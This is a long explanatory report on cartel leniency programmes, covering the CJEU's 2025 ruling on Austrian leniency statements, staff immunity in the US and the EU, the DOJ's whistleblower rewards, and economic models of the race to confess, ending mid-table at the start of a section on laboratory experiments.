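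The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 30 October 2025* (2025) concerns two construction companies that applied for leniency in Austria on 2 July 2019 and received a reduced fine from the cartel court in October 2021. Meanwhile, the prosecutor was investigating them and many others for rigging bids for public contracts, a crime that carries up to three years in prison. Austrian public bodies must assist one another, so the cartel court and the competition authority handed over their files, including the leniency statements. The prosecutor added these to the criminal file and in December 2021 told the police to make further enquiries based on them.

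The companies argued that EU law protected their statements from everyone, prosecutors included. The Court disagreed in part:

- **Transfer.** A member state may require its competition authority to give leniency statements to prosecutors, so long as the arrangement does not undermine the effectiveness of EU cartel law.
- **Supporting documents.** The ECN+ Directive's special protection covers the statements themselves, but not the documents and information that a company supplies to explain or prove them.
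- **Access.** Other suspects may read the statements to defend themselves. Victims who want compensation may not.

The Court reasoned that a state can't withhold evidence from an accused person just because it belongs to a protected category. A court must weigh the reasons for secrecy in each case. Victims don't need the evidence to defend themselves, and giving them access through the criminal file would have defeated the ban that applies in damages cases.

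The ruling therefore stops claimants from obtaining confessions by one route, but prosecutors may still read them. The Court acknowledged that passing on self-incriminating statements could discourage companies from applying, but it did not forbid prosecutors to use them as leads. It largely left national courts to decide when a transfer would undermine EU law, so a lawyer advising a company in another member state still cannot be sure who may receive its statement.

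Prosecutors can also pass information back to competition authorities. Austria's, the BWB, reports that the prosecutor later gave it new facts about Strabag, whose companies had paid a reduced fine of €45.37 million. A higher court then ordered the cartel court to continue the proceedings against the group. A confession that leaves out part of the cartel is therefore riskier when prosecutors are investigating the same companies.

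The French competition authority also sends files to the public prosecutor, but it names the people it thinks should escape punishment, a rule it cites in its leniency notice (Autorité de la concurrence, 2023). Managers there can at least expect the prosecutor to know who cooperated when deciding whom to charge.

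## Whom immunity covers: companies and individuals under criminal and administrative law

A company has to confess through its employees, and the employees who know most about a cartel are usually those who ran it. They may face penalties themselves, and if the company's immunity does not cover them, they have good reason to keep quiet or to go to the authorities without telling their employer.

The risk to individuals depends on the country. In the United States, the Antitrust Division prosecutes both companies and individuals, and price-fixing carries up to ten years in prison. The European Commission can fine only companies. Several EU member states also punish managers, but often through a different body from the one that fines the company. Norrin's sales manager, who attended the ship-coatings meetings, therefore risks prison in the United States but no penalty from the Commission. His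 risk in Europe depends on where Norrin sold coatings.

### Which employees American leniency protects

The Justice Department ranks prison and other personal penalties above every other deterrent to cartels in *Criminal Enforcement*, the antitrust chapter of the manual for federal prosecutors. The Antitrust Division typically asks judges to imprison people convicted in its cases.

Type A leniency, for companies that confess before the Division has heard of the cartel, automatically protects current staff who cooperate. Under Type B, where the Division has discretion, current staff must also admit their wrongdoing and give help that advances the investigation.

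Neither rule guarantees protection for former staff. After the Division revised its guidance in 2017, the law firm Skadden (2017) warned that applicants and their present and former employees could be less sure of a good outcome. Suppose Norrin's manager took over the cartel meetings from a predecessor who retired two years ago. Norrin's marker can protect the manager, but the predecessor has to make his own arrangement with prosecutors, even though he may know more about the cartel's early years.

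A company that comes second can do less to protect its staff. Outside the leniency policy, the Division protects individuals from prosecution as part of a company's settlement only in extraordinary circumstances and with written approval from the head of the Division. If Halden pleads guilty in Washington, its managers may still face charges.

### When an employee applies alone

Since 1994, individuals have also been able to seek leniency from the Division on their own behalf. The conditions are largely those of Type A, but an individual does not have to show that the report was prompt or try to compensate victims. There is no Type B for individuals, so anyone who applies too late has to seek a separate deal with prosecutors.

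According to the practitioners' guide *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, the programme intentionally creates potential friction between a company and its culpable employees. Much of the friction comes from the Antitrust Division's rule that only one organisation or individual can receive leniency for each conspiracy. A former Division official quotes this rule from the Division's published answers in King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026).

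Suppose Norrin's manager had gone to his own lawyer instead of Norrin's that Monday, and had applied to the Division before Norrin knew anything.

| | Norrin files first | The manager files first |
|---|---|---|
| **Norrin** | Type A leniency | No Type A, and probably no leniency at all |
| **The manager** | No charges if he cooperates | No charges if he cooperates |
| **Colleagues who also took part** | No charges if they cooperate | May face charges |

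The manager escapes prosecution either way, so he has little reason to race an employer he trusts to confess quickly. But if he suspects the board will delay, or that Halden will apply first, he is better off applying alone. His colleagues then lose the protection Norrin could have obtained for them.

### UBS and the limits of one enforcer's leniency

Leniency from the Antitrust Division does not bind the rest of the Justice Department, as the Swiss bank UBS learned.

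Antitrust leniency did not protect UBS from enforcers who treated its conduct as something other than a cartel. The bank's traders had manipulated the yen version of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, and the Antitrust Division gave it conditional leniency for possible antitrust violations. The Justice Department's Criminal Division still pursued the same conduct as fraud. In December 2012 UBS's Japanese subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud, and the group agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to American, British and Swiss authorities. A year later the European Commission gave UBS immunity for its part in the yen Libor cartels, sparing it a fine that the Commission estimated at about €2.5 billion.

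Leniency for UBS did not protect all its traders either. Tom Hayes had left the bank in 2009, and in December 2012 American prosecutors charged him with price-fixing as well as fraud.

### Article 23: protecting staff across the EU

Article 23 of the ECN+ Directive ties a company's immunity to protection for its staff. It covers current and former directors, managers and other employees of a company that applies for immunity, whether to the Commission or to a national competition authority (NCA). Member states must fully protect these people from administrative penalties, such as personal fines, on three conditions:

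- The company discloses its part in the cartel and is the first to submit the evidence needed for immunity.
- The person actively cooperates with the competition authority pursuing the case.
- The company applied before the authorities made the person aware of the proceedings that could lead to the penalty.

The same conditions apply to criminal penalties, but the person must also cooperate with the prosecutor. If the competition authority and the prosecutor are in different countries, the NCA in the prosecutor's country must put them in contact.

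Article 23 has several limits. It does not require member states to protect the staff of a company that gets only a reduced fine. It applies only to penalties under laws with mainly the same aims as EU cartel law, so a manager who also bribed a buyer could still face bribery charges. Victims can still claim compensation. A member state may also offer less than full protection against criminal penalties if its basic legal principles require this. Its authorities may then weigh the person's help against the interest in prosecution and reduce the penalty instead of dropping it, so a manager there cannot be sure that cooperating will remove the penalty entirely.

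The managers at Norrin and Halden are in opposite positions. Halden has the immunity marker in Brussels. If it perfects the marker, Article 23 protects its cooperating managers from national penalties for the hull-coatings cartel, but they remain exposed in Washington. Norrin's manager is safe in Washington if he cooperates, but Article 23 does not protect him for hull coatings because Norrin came second in Brussels. If he lives in a member state that prosecutes managers, he may hesitate to give the Division a confession that could also interest prosecutors at home.

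### Two decisions in Austria

In Austria, the competition authority investigates cartels, the cartel court sets the companies' fines, and the public prosecutor brings criminal cases over bid-rigging. Article 23 would not oblige Austria to protect the staff of the two construction companies whose leniency statements reached the prosecutor, because the companies received reduced fines instead of immunity.

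| | United States | European Commission | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts against companies | Antitrust Division | Commission | Competition authority and cartel court |
| Who acts against people | Antitrust Division | Nobody | Public prosecutor, for bid-rigging |
| Protection for staff of an immunity applicant | Guaranteed under Type A, discretionary under Type B | No penalty from the Commission, and Article 23 limits national ones | Article 23, with its exceptions |
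| Protection for staff of later applicants | Case by case | No penalty from the Commission, but Article 23 does not apply | Not required by Article 23 |

An American company can settle its own antitrust liability and its employees' in one negotiation. Where one authority decides on the company and another on its employees, a manager has to estimate how the prosecutor will use a confession made to the other authority. Some managers will probably refuse to help their companies confess, which may stop some companies from applying for leniency.

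### Paying people to report

On 8 July 2025 the Antitrust Division began offering rewards to people who report cartels, under a memorandum it signed with the US Postal Service's law enforcement bodies. According to Mondaq's *DOJ's New Whistleblower Rewards Program Raises Stakes For Antitrust Compliance*, the Postal Service can legally pay whistleblowers and the Justice Department cannot. The crime must therefore have harmed the Postal Service in some identifiable way, though the harm can be trivial.

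To qualify for a reward under the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program*, a person must voluntarily provide original information that leads to criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million. The Division decides whether to pay, but an eligible person can normally expect 15–30% of the money. If courts fined the three coatings companies $200 million in total, the reward would normally be $30–60 million.

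The information has to be new to the Division, even if the Division already knows about the cartel. King & Spalding give the example of an employee who explains coded messages to prosecutors who are already investigating. Several people can share a reward, and Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces New Whistleblower Reward Program* (2025) points out that members of the cartel can qualify too. But a report is not voluntary if the person makes it after receiving a subpoena, or already has a duty to provide the information as part of an employer's leniency application.

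The memorandum contains two different 120-day rules. Under the first, if someone reports inside their company and then goes to the Division within 120 days, the Division treats the date of the internal report as the date they came forward. An employee who tells the compliance department on 1 March and the Division on 20 June, 111 days later, is treated as having reported on 1 March. If the employee waits until 1 July, the earlier date no longer counts.

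The second rule applies to directors, officers, and compliance and audit staff who learn of a cartel through someone else's internal report. They generally must wait 120 days before using that information to claim a reward, which is meant to give the company time to investigate and seek leniency. Skadden (2025) explains that for compliance and audit staff, the period can run from the day they told the audit committee or a senior legal or compliance officer. According to Arnold & Porter's *Bounty Hunting* (2025), people can report sooner if they reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to prevent certain serious harms or obstruction of an investigation.

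Neither rule reserves the company's place in the leniency queue. On day two a rival can request a marker, or an ordinary employee can go to the Division. The company's duty to report promptly also continues throughout.

### The first award

On 29 January 2026 the Division announced its first reward, $1 million to an unnamed person who had reported bid-rigging in online used-car auctions. According to Mondaq's *DOJ's First Antitrust Whistleblower Payout Signals A New Enforcement Playbook*, in late 2020 EBLOCK bought another auction platform whose staff were rigging bids and placing fake ones to raise prices. The staff continued after the purchase and hid the scheme from EBLOCK. EBLOCK rejected the conduct when it found out and later cooperated with investigators, but the Division found that it had not acted immediately to end the scheme.

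EBLOCK agreed to pay a criminal fine of $3.28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. The whistleblower's reward was 30.5% of the fine, slightly above the 30% maximum that King & Spalding quote from the memorandum. The link with the Postal Service was loose. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Antitrust Whistleblower Award* (2026), someone had mailed documents connected with the scheme.

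EBLOCK probably could not have used the Division's special rule for buyers of companies. Under the Justice Department's manual, a buyer that reports the acquired company's cartel can expect to avoid prosecution, but only if it reports before the purchase closes. EBLOCK discovered the scheme after closing, so it would have needed ordinary leniency. An insider reported the scheme to the Division instead.

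### Do rewards speed up company confessions or undercut them?

The case for rewards is that they make silence riskier for companies. If eight employees know about a cartel and, without rewards, each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any month, the chance that at least one reports within six months is about 21%. If rewards raise each person's monthly chance to 2%, it rises to 62%. In the example with two firms, a chance of discovery above 30% made even a firm that fully trusted its partner confess. The figures are invented, but they show how a modest change in each employee's behaviour can matter a lot to a company.

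A marker also protects the company from some of this risk. King & Spalding argue that once a company holds one, its employees probably lose their chance of a reward, because they then have a duty to cooperate. This gives a company that learns of a cartel another reason to apply the same day.

Rewards may also lead fewer companies to confess, because a company can't confess to a cartel that its lawyers haven't heard of. Before July 2025, Norrin's manager could have told the company's lawyer without giving up any money. Now, if he tells the lawyer and Norrin gets a marker the next day, he may lose a reward of tens of millions of dollars. He could argue that the first 120-day rule dates his report to Monday, before Norrin applied. But the memorandum is not explicit about how that rule fits with the exclusion of people who must cooperate under their employer's application, so going straight to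 the Division is the safer way to earn the reward.

If he does, Norrin loses Type A leniency and the guarantee for its staff. If he also applies for individual leniency, Norrin may lose its chance of any leniency. King & Spalding think that someone could receive both a reward and individual leniency, which would give guilty employees a much stronger reason than before to apply alone. They note that the narrow conditions for individual leniency limit the danger to companies.

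In September 2025 Omeed Assefi, who led the Division's criminal enforcement, suggested that company leniency might soon be available only to applicants who testify before a grand jury and, if necessary, at trial, according to Mondaq's *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment*. King & Spalding report that leniency already almost always involves helping prosecutors obtain such testimony, so the change may be small. But it would give employees who dread testifying against colleagues less reason to encourage the company to apply.

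Assefi has said that the rewards have had a "massive effect on case generation". That may well be right, but when an investigation starts with an employee's tip, the company might otherwise have reported the conduct itself. In the case that led to the first award, EBLOCK knew about the scheme and did not report it first, which is consistent with rewards exposing companies that would have stayed silent. But nobody outside the Division can tell whether EBLOCK would have applied for leniency if it had had more time.

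The better test would be to compare the number of companies requesting markers before and after July 2025, separated by whether an employee had already reported. A fall in applications after the launch could still be part of an older decline, because Latham & Watkins' *DOJ Antitrust Division Awards First Ever Whistleblower Payout* describes the rewards as a response to a shortage of cases that already existed under the leniency programme.

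## Formal models of the race, with one enforcer and with several

Whether rewards, waivers or prompt-reporting rules bring in more confessions depends on how a company weighs confessing against keeping quiet. Economists have modelled that choice for more than twenty years, mostly with one authority and occasionally with two.

### What holds a cartel together

No court will enforce a cartel agreement, so a cartel lasts only while each member earns more by keeping to it than by undercutting the others. Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, model two identical firms that face this choice in every period. If both keep the price high, each earns a profit of *B* per period. If one secretly undercuts the other, it takes the whole market and earns 2*B* in that period, but afterward the firms compete and earn no profit.

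Suppose the fine is 100 and the authority has a 20% chance in each period of finding the evidence by itself. Suppose a firm values money next period at 80% of money now, so a steady income is worth five times one period's amount. These figures are invented, but the steps are Chen and Rey's.

Without leniency, keeping to the cartel is worth 5(*B* − 20). A firm that undercuts expects 2*B* − 20, because it has still taken part in an illegal agreement and still risks the fine. Keeping to the cartel is worth at least as much as undercutting when *B* is 26.7 or more, and less profitable cartels collapse.

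If the first firm to confess gets immunity, a firm that undercuts can confess in the same period and keep its 2*B* without risking a fine. The cartel then holds only if 5(*B* − 20) is at least 2*B*, which requires *B* to be at least 33.3. Leniency therefore prevents cartels with profits between 26.7 and 33.3, even though no firm in those industries ever applies for it.

Spagnolo (2004), in *Divide et Impera*, focuses on this effect on trust. Under the leniency programmes that governments run, which he calls "moderate", a member that betrays the cartel escapes the fine and is safer from the other members' punishment. An earlier version, *Divide et Impera. Optimal Deterrence Mechanisms Against Cartels and Organized Crime*, adds that leniency makes collusion riskier in a technical sense. Roughly, a choice is risky if a firm with no idea what its partner will do would abandon it. In the two-firm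 example with a cartel profit of 30, a firm does better to confess if it thinks the chance of its partner confessing is above one in six, so it would confess at even odds.

### When the members confess by agreement

Leniency also lowers the fines that cartel members expect to pay, and they may be able to exploit this together. In Chen and Rey's model, firms can agree to fix prices, confess in every period and start again. Each time, they race to confess, and each has an equal chance of being first.

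With full immunity for the first, each firm expects a fine of 50 per period. Keeping to this arrangement is worth 5(*B* − 50) and undercutting is worth 2*B* − 50, so the cartel needs a profit of at least 66.7. A silent cartel needs less, so the scheme doesn't sustain any cartel that would otherwise have failed. But if the authority pays the first firm a reward on top of immunity, each firm expects to pay less under the scheme.

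| Share of the fine cancelled for the first to confess | Profit a silent cartel needs | Profit a confessing cartel needs | Cartels deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 133.3 | Below 26.7 |
| 100% | 33.3 | 66.7 | Below 33.3 |
| 133% (immunity and a reward of 33) | 44.4 | 44.4 | Below 44.4 |
| 180% (immunity and a reward of 80) | 60.0 | 13.3 | Below 13.3 |

The best rate is the one at which the two kinds of cartel need the same profit. Chen and Rey's formula for this rate is (1 − ρ) / (1 − δ/2), where ρ is the chance of detection without a confession and δ is the value of next period's money relative to this period's. It gives 133% here. A weaker authority should offer more, because a silent cartel is less likely to be caught. The bottom row shows that too generous a rate does worse than no leniency at all. Experimenters have tested this prediction in the laboratory.

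Spagnolo's preferred programme, "courageous" leniency, goes further than the bottom row. It gives the first firm to report all the fines collected from the others, and he finds that with high enough fines it would deter every cartel. With two firms, the first to report avoids its own fine and receives the other's, which amounts to a 200% reduction. In Chen and Rey's model, the two firms could then collude and both confess in every period at no average cost, since one would pay 100 and the other would receive it. So the case for very large rewards depends on whether a convicted cartel can start again. Chen and Rey find that larger rewards become safe if the authority watches an exposed industry closely enough to stop it colluding for a while.

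Harrington (2013), in *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information*, thinks that cartels that confess on purpose don't look empirically relevant. Chen and Rey accept that such cartels are rarely seen, but in their model they should appear only when leniency is too generous, and they think actual programmes are probably less generous than the optimum. The rarity of these cartels therefore doesn't show that they would stay rare under much larger rewards.

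### How leniency can create a cartel

*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) had already found that leniency could encourage collusion. In its model, the authority first reviews an industry and, if nobody confesses, spends another period trying to prove its case. Every firm that confesses during the review pays the same reduced fine, and the cartel resumes after a period of enforced competition.

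A cartel whose members always confess survives only if the chance of a review in each period is below

(cartel profit − (1 − δ) × cheating profit − δ × competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit + reduced fine).

If the cartel profit is 10, the cheating profit 20, the competitive profit zero, δ 0.8 and the full fine 100, the cartel fails once the authority reviews it in more than 6 / (10 + reduced fine) of periods. That threshold is 5.5% if confession earns no reduction and 60% if confession cancels the fine.

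An authority that reviews this industry 30% of the time, and convicts in 90% of reviews even when no firm confesses, would prevent the cartel if it offered no leniency. If it offers full leniency, the firms form the cartel and confess at every review. But if the authority has the staff to review the industry only 10% of the time, the cartel forms with or without leniency. Leniency then helps, because the members confess at once instead of continuing to collude while investigators build a case.

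Motta and Polo conclude that an authority with enough resources to prevent cartels with full fines should not offer leniency, whereas one with moderate resources should cancel the fine completely for firms that confess. This is partly because the authority has a fixed number of investigators, who can work in a few large teams or many small ones. Large teams win more of their cases but can review fewer industries. If confessing firms pay no fine, the authority needs only a conviction rate high enough that firms prefer to confess, about 20% in the example, and can spread its investigators over more industries. An authority with very few resources cannot reach even that rate, so leniency does not help it.

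### Where these models part company

Motta and Polo report that restricting leniency to the first firm makes it less effective. Chen and Rey find the opposite. In their model, if both firms could have immunity, a cartel of any size could confess in every period without penalty, and the authority could at best deter as many cartels as it would without leniency. The two papers address slightly different questions. Motta and Polo value confessions mainly because they end existing cartels quickly, while Chen and Rey consider only which cartels form. Which cartels form seems the more important question, and the first-come rule that most authorities use fits Chen and Rey's answer to it.

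They also disagree about leniency for firms that confess before any investigation has begun. Motta and Polo find it useless, because a firm that judged the cartel worthwhile when it joined has learned nothing new since and so has no reason to confess until the authority opens a review. Chen and Rey find that such leniency is always worth offering.

This difference comes from what each model assumes about a firm that cheats on its cartel. In Motta and Polo's model, a firm that undercuts its partners is no longer colluding, so the authority acquits it and it doesn't need leniency. In Chen and Rey's model, the firm remains liable for the agreement, so immunity makes cheating more attractive. The law is closer to Chen and Rey's model, since authorities punish the agreement itself and not just the high price. Motta and Polo also admit that their result depends on nothing changing over time. Firms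 might confess early if fines grew with the age of the cartel, or if more cautious managers took over.

Chen and Rey find that leniency during an investigation is most useful when the authority's investigations are unlikely to succeed without a confession. If they usually succeed, the authority is granting leniency for evidence it would soon have had anyway.

In their model, the popular rule that a firm may use leniency only once works badly. Cartel members can confess together the first time and then resume. Since nobody can threaten to confess again, the second cartel is as stable as if leniency did not exist. Close supervision of exposed industries weakens this result but doesn't reverse it.

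### Fear of the authority and fear of the rival

In all these models the firms know the same things, so either all of them want to confess or none does. Harrington points out that real applicants usually come forward alone, and that nothing suggests their partners expected it. He explains this with a model in which each firm has a private estimate of how likely the authority is to convict without help.

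Firms could easily hold different estimates of the risk they face. Cartel members sell to different customers, and one may have heard a complaint that the others have not. After a raid, each firm knows best what the inspectors took from its own offices. A firm in two cartels may learn of an investigation into one before its partners in the other do. Harrington's example is Archer Daniels Midland, which was in the citric acid and sodium gluconate cartels. The investigation of the first led to the discovery of the second, whose other members would probably have known less about the danger than Archer Daniels Midland did.

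A firm may confess for two reasons. It may fear that the authority will convict it, which Harrington calls the prosecution effect. Or it may think the authority's case is weak but fear that a partner will confess first, which is the pre-emption effect.

Suppose a cartel has ended, the fine is 100, and the first firm to confess still has to pay 10, perhaps in damages. A firm thinks the authority has only a 5% chance of winning without a confession. If the firm is sure its partner will stay silent, it expects to pay 5 if it stays silent and 10 if it confesses, so it stays silent. If it thinks its partner will confess with probability *x*, the expected cost of silence is 5(1 − *x*) + 100*x*. The expected cost of confessing is 10(1 − *x*) + 55*x*, because two firms that both confess are equally likely to be first. Confessing is cheaper when *x* is above 10%.

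The partner makes the same calculation with its own estimate of the case's strength. Each firm knows that the other may have seen signs of a stronger case. Harrington shows that if leniency cancels enough of the fine, every firm confesses, however weak it thinks the case is. If the firms had the same information, they would keep quiet when the case was weak.

This amplifies the effect of tougher enforcement. If the authority improves its conviction rate, each firm becomes a little more likely to confess out of fear of the authority, which makes its partner more likely to confess out of fear of the firm, and so on. But if the authority could never convict without help, firms that settled on the outcome best for all of them would keep quiet, with no reason to suspect each other. An authority with no investigators of its own therefore could not rely on a race.

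Harrington's model covers only what happens after a cartel has collapsed, so it doesn't show whether the extra suspicion stops cartels from forming. In Sauvagnat's *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (2010), the authority has the private information instead. Companies cannot tell whether its case is strong or weak, so it can obtain confessions even when the case is weak.

### Two authorities that share nothing

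Choi and Gerlach (2010), in *Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation*, put two firms in two countries, each with its own authority and its own queue. The countries are identical. In every period, the following happens:

1. The firms decide whether to collude in each country and set their prices.
2. Each authority has a chance α of receiving a lead, such as a customer's complaint, and opens an investigation if it does.
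3. Both firms decide at the same moment whether to confess to neither authority, one or both. The first to confess in a country pays nothing there, and the second pays the full fine *F*.
4. If nobody confesses in a country under investigation, the authority convicts both firms with chance β.

A conviction stops the cartel in that country for one period. If either firm breaks the agreement, by undercutting or by confessing when it had promised not to, both cartels end for good.

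That last rule gives firms with business in both countries an advantage over local ones. Suppose the cartel earns 10 per period in each country, 5 for each firm. The fine is 55, α is 10%, β is 50%, and next period's money is worth 90% of this period's. An investigation opens against two local firms. A firm that keeps quiet is equally likely to keep its profit of 5 or pay the fine of 55, so it expects to lose 25 this period. Continuing the cartel is worth only 18 to each firm, so each does better to confess alone, pay nothing and let the cartel end. Local firms in this position can collude only if they both confess whenever an investigation opens.

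Now suppose the same two firms operate in both countries, and both authorities open investigations. The firms can agree to confess in the first country and keep quiet in the second. Silence in the second country still costs each firm 25 this period. But a firm that broke the agreement and confessed there too would lose the future profits of both cartels, worth about 36, so it keeps quiet.

If only one authority investigates, the firms confess to neither authority, for the same reason. Choi and Gerlach conclude that when authorities share no information, multinational firms confess less than local firms and can sustain cartels that local firms could not. Earlier theory found that operating in several markets helps cartels when the markets differ. In Choi and Gerlach's model, the markets start out identical, and the firms create the difference by confessing in one of them.

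### What sharing changes

Choi and Gerlach then let the authorities cooperate in two stages. In the first, the authorities exchange leads and the results of their own investigations but keep leniency applications secret. A lead in one country now opens an investigation in both. If either authority proves its case, the other can use the evidence, so with a β of 25% the chance of conviction in both countries is about 44%. Choi and Gerlach cite the thermal fax paper cartel, in which American prosecutors convicted companies with the help of documents from Canada.

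In the model, this kind of sharing always helps because it makes staying silent riskier. Firms confess at least as often, and some cartels never form.

In the second stage the authorities also share leniency applications, and a confession in one country leads to a conviction in the other. The table shows what each firm expects to lose in the current period once both investigations are open. The cartel profit is again 10 per country, and the fine is now 30.

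| What the firms do | Expected loss if β is 25% | Expected loss if β is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Confess to neither authority | 20.6 | 42.5 |
| Confess to one, which keeps the application secret | 18.8 | 27.5 |
| Confess to one, which shares the application | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Confess to both | 30.0 | 30.0 |

When the authorities keep applications secret, the firms confess to only one authority in both columns. If the authorities share applications, confessing to only one is the worst choice, because each firm then has an even chance of paying the fine in one country and is certain to pay it in the other. The firms therefore confess to both or to neither. If the authorities win a quarter of their cases, the firms confess to neither, so sharing loses the authorities the one confession they would have had. If the authorities win half, the firms confess to both.

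Sharing applications can also prevent the cartel. With a β of 50% and a fine of 33 instead of 30, the firms can sustain a cartel if the authorities keep applications secret, but not if they share them.

So sharing leniency applications backfires when authorities are weak and fines are small compared with cartel profits. Choi and Gerlach think their results justify the authorities' caution, and they note that Hammond had given much the same reason for the American policy of not passing on an applicant's information without consent. But their model favours sharing when authorities are strong, so the results justify caution only for weak ones.

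Secrecy makes it attractive to confess to only one authority, but a company that does so still risks prosecution by others. In a ductile iron pipe cartel, a Canadian company pleaded guilty in Canada in 1995 and received a reduced fine. It remained at risk in the United States, where the investigation continued but ended for lack of evidence.

The model is limited in two ways as a description of races. Its firms choose together where to confess and always choose the same country, so it excludes cases like that of Norrin and Halden, the ship-coatings makers, which ended up first in different queues because neither knew what the other was doing. Both firms in the model also have the same information, which leaves out Harrington's pre-emption effect. That effect would probably increase confessions in all three regimes, and a firm that has just failed to get a marker in one country has an especially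 strong reason to fear that a rival will be first in the next.

The assumption that a shared application always produces a conviction is less of a problem. Choi and Gerlach report that making conviction uncertain added no new effects of interest.

### Authorities with interests of their own

In that model the authorities follow a rule, but a real authority chooses how hard to work, and its choice affects its neighbours. In Choi and Gerlach (2009), *International Antitrust Enforcement and Multi-Market Contact*, demand links the markets, and the end of one cartel can break up a cartel in a neighbouring market. An authority can therefore benefit from a case it did not bring. They find that this creates a free-rider problem as economies become more integrated, and that separate authorities may enforce too much or too little compared with what would be best for everyone.

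A free-riding authority also weakens the race, because companies rarely confess where they expect no case.

*Coordinating Antitrust Policies Against International Cartels* models two authorities that each choose between offering leniency and relying on ordinary investigations. News of a cartel in one country reaches the other, so each authority's best policy depends on the other's. In *Of Course Collusion Should Be Prosecuted. But Maybe…*, Garcia, Paz y Miño and Torrens model authorities that each pursue their own country's welfare when deciding whether to prosecute domestic and foreign firms. They present the model as a case for international antitrust agreements.

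Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti (2013), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders*, find that when companies collude in several products, linking leniency across those products can reduce both detection and deterrence. Companies then have a reason to set up "sacrificial" cartels in minor products, which they can confess to in order to protect more valuable ones. By analogy, an arrangement that let a company confess in a small country and benefit in a large one might invite the same tactic. Requiring the confession to cover everything for which the company wanted protection would be safer.

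### An illustration with five authorities

None of these models has more than two authorities, while a company like Tarrow, the pump-seal maker, has to consider six. The formula below shows how many queues a company has to win. Its figures are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Suppose *K* authorities can each fine a company *F*. If the whole cartel keeps quiet, each authority has a probability *p* of catching the company, so silence costs it *pKF* on average. If the company confesses and wins immunity from *m* authorities, each of the others has a probability *s* of fining it, so confession costs it (*K* − *m*)*sF* on average. Normally *s* is much larger than *p*, because a confession leads to inspections, publicity and tips between authorities.

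With five authorities, *p* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.8, silence costs the company 1.0*F*. If the company can be first in three of the five queues, confessing costs it 1.6*F* from the other two authorities, so it stays silent. If it can be first in four, confessing costs 0.8*F*, so it confesses. If all five authorities shared a single queue and the company were first in it, confessing would cost nothing.

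Confession is cheaper when the share of queues the company wins, *m*/*K*, exceeds 1 − *p*/*s*. In the example, it has to win more than 75% of them. The next table gives the smallest number of wins out of five queues that makes confession cheaper.

| Chance of being caught if silent (*p*) | *s* = 0.4 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

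Only the ratio of *p* to *s* matters. If both double, the company needs to win the same number of queues. This helps explain why Choi and Gerlach get opposite results for different kinds of sharing. Exchanging leads between authorities raises *p*, which makes silence riskier, while passing on a company's confession raises *s*, which makes a partial win less valuable. However, the formula holds *m* fixed, so it doesn't account for firms in their model that respond to sharing by confessing everywhere.

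If the fines differ, each queue counts in proportion to its fine. Tarrow expected fines totalling €300 million and lost only the queue in Brazil, where €30 million was at stake. It came first in queues covering 90% of the total, above the 75% it needed. If it had lost only the European Commission's queue, where €90 million was at stake, the figure would have been 70%. With the same *p* and *s*, it would then have done better never to confess, even though it would still have been first in five of the six queues.

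The formula does not depend on what the authorities enforce, so it would also apply if one of them verified compliance with an AI treaty.

The zero cost under a single queue assumes that the company is first in it. If the company has a 70% chance of being first in each of the five separate queues, it expects to lose 1.5 of them, at a cost of 1.2*F*. With the same 70% chance in a single queue, it would lose in all five countries 30% of the time, and its expected cost would be the same. A single queue therefore makes confession more attractive on average only if it improves the company's chance of being first. It probably does so for a company that moves before its rivals, because one filing takes less time than five and a rival can't get ahead in the country that the company reaches last. The rival's chance falls by the same amount.

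Rivals also raise the expected cost of silence, which the formula calculates as if nobody else would confess. Let *r* be the chance that another member confesses first at all five authorities. If that happens, a silent company faces the higher risk *s* at all five, so its expected cost rises from 1.0*F* to (1 + 3*r*)*F*. A company that can win only three queues, at a cost of 1.6*F*, should now confess if *r* is above one in five. This pre-emption effect is the main reason to think that separate queues discourage fewer confessions than the simple formula suggests.

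Damages, by contrast, discourage confession. Immunity cancels the fine, but customers can still sue, and a confession gives them a case they might never have had. Suppose that in every country where the cartel comes to light, the company also pays damages equal to a fraction *d* of the fine. With four wins, confession now costs 4*d* + 0.8(1 + *d*) and silence costs 1 + *d*, both in units of *F*, so confession is cheaper only if *d* is below about 5%. Under a single queue, confession costs 5*d* and is cheaper if *d* is below 25%.

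Filing costs can matter too when confessing saves little. With four wins the company saves only 0.2*F* by confessing, so if each of the five applications costs 4% of a fine in lawyers' fees and staff time, the saving disappears. The formula also leaves out the profit the cartel would go on earning, which gives a company another reason to keep quiet.

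## Laboratory experiments and cross-country studies of whether leniency deters cartels

In theoretical models, leniency can break up cartels or, if badly designed, help them last. Authorities can't tell which is happening by counting their cases, because they don't know how many cartels they missed. If an authority convicts twice as many cartels after it introduces leniency, it may be catching a larger share of them, or there may be more cartels to catch.

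Some economists run laboratory games, in which they can see every cartel that forms. Others study real companies and look for traces of hidden cartels in court records and company accounts.

### Groups of three in Amsterdam

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, paid students in Amsterdam to act as rival firms, in 52 groups of three. In each of at least 20 periods, every student chose a price from 101 to 110. The student with the lowest price made all the sales and earned the price minus 100, and students who tied for lowest shared this profit. If all three charged 110, each earned 3.33 points, but a student who dropped to 109 earned 9. Each group played under one of four sets of rules:

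- **No talking.** The students could not discuss prices.
- **Talking.** They could discuss prices for a minute if all three agreed to, but nothing bound them to the result.
- **Fines.** A group that talked had formed a cartel. It then ran a 15% risk of detection in each period, with a fine of 10% of that period's revenue.
- **Leniency.** The fines were the same, but each member could report the cartel, at a cost of one point, after seeing the market price. The first to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid all of it.

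| Rules | Periods in which the group formed a cartel | Periods with a price above the competitive 101 |
|---|---|---|
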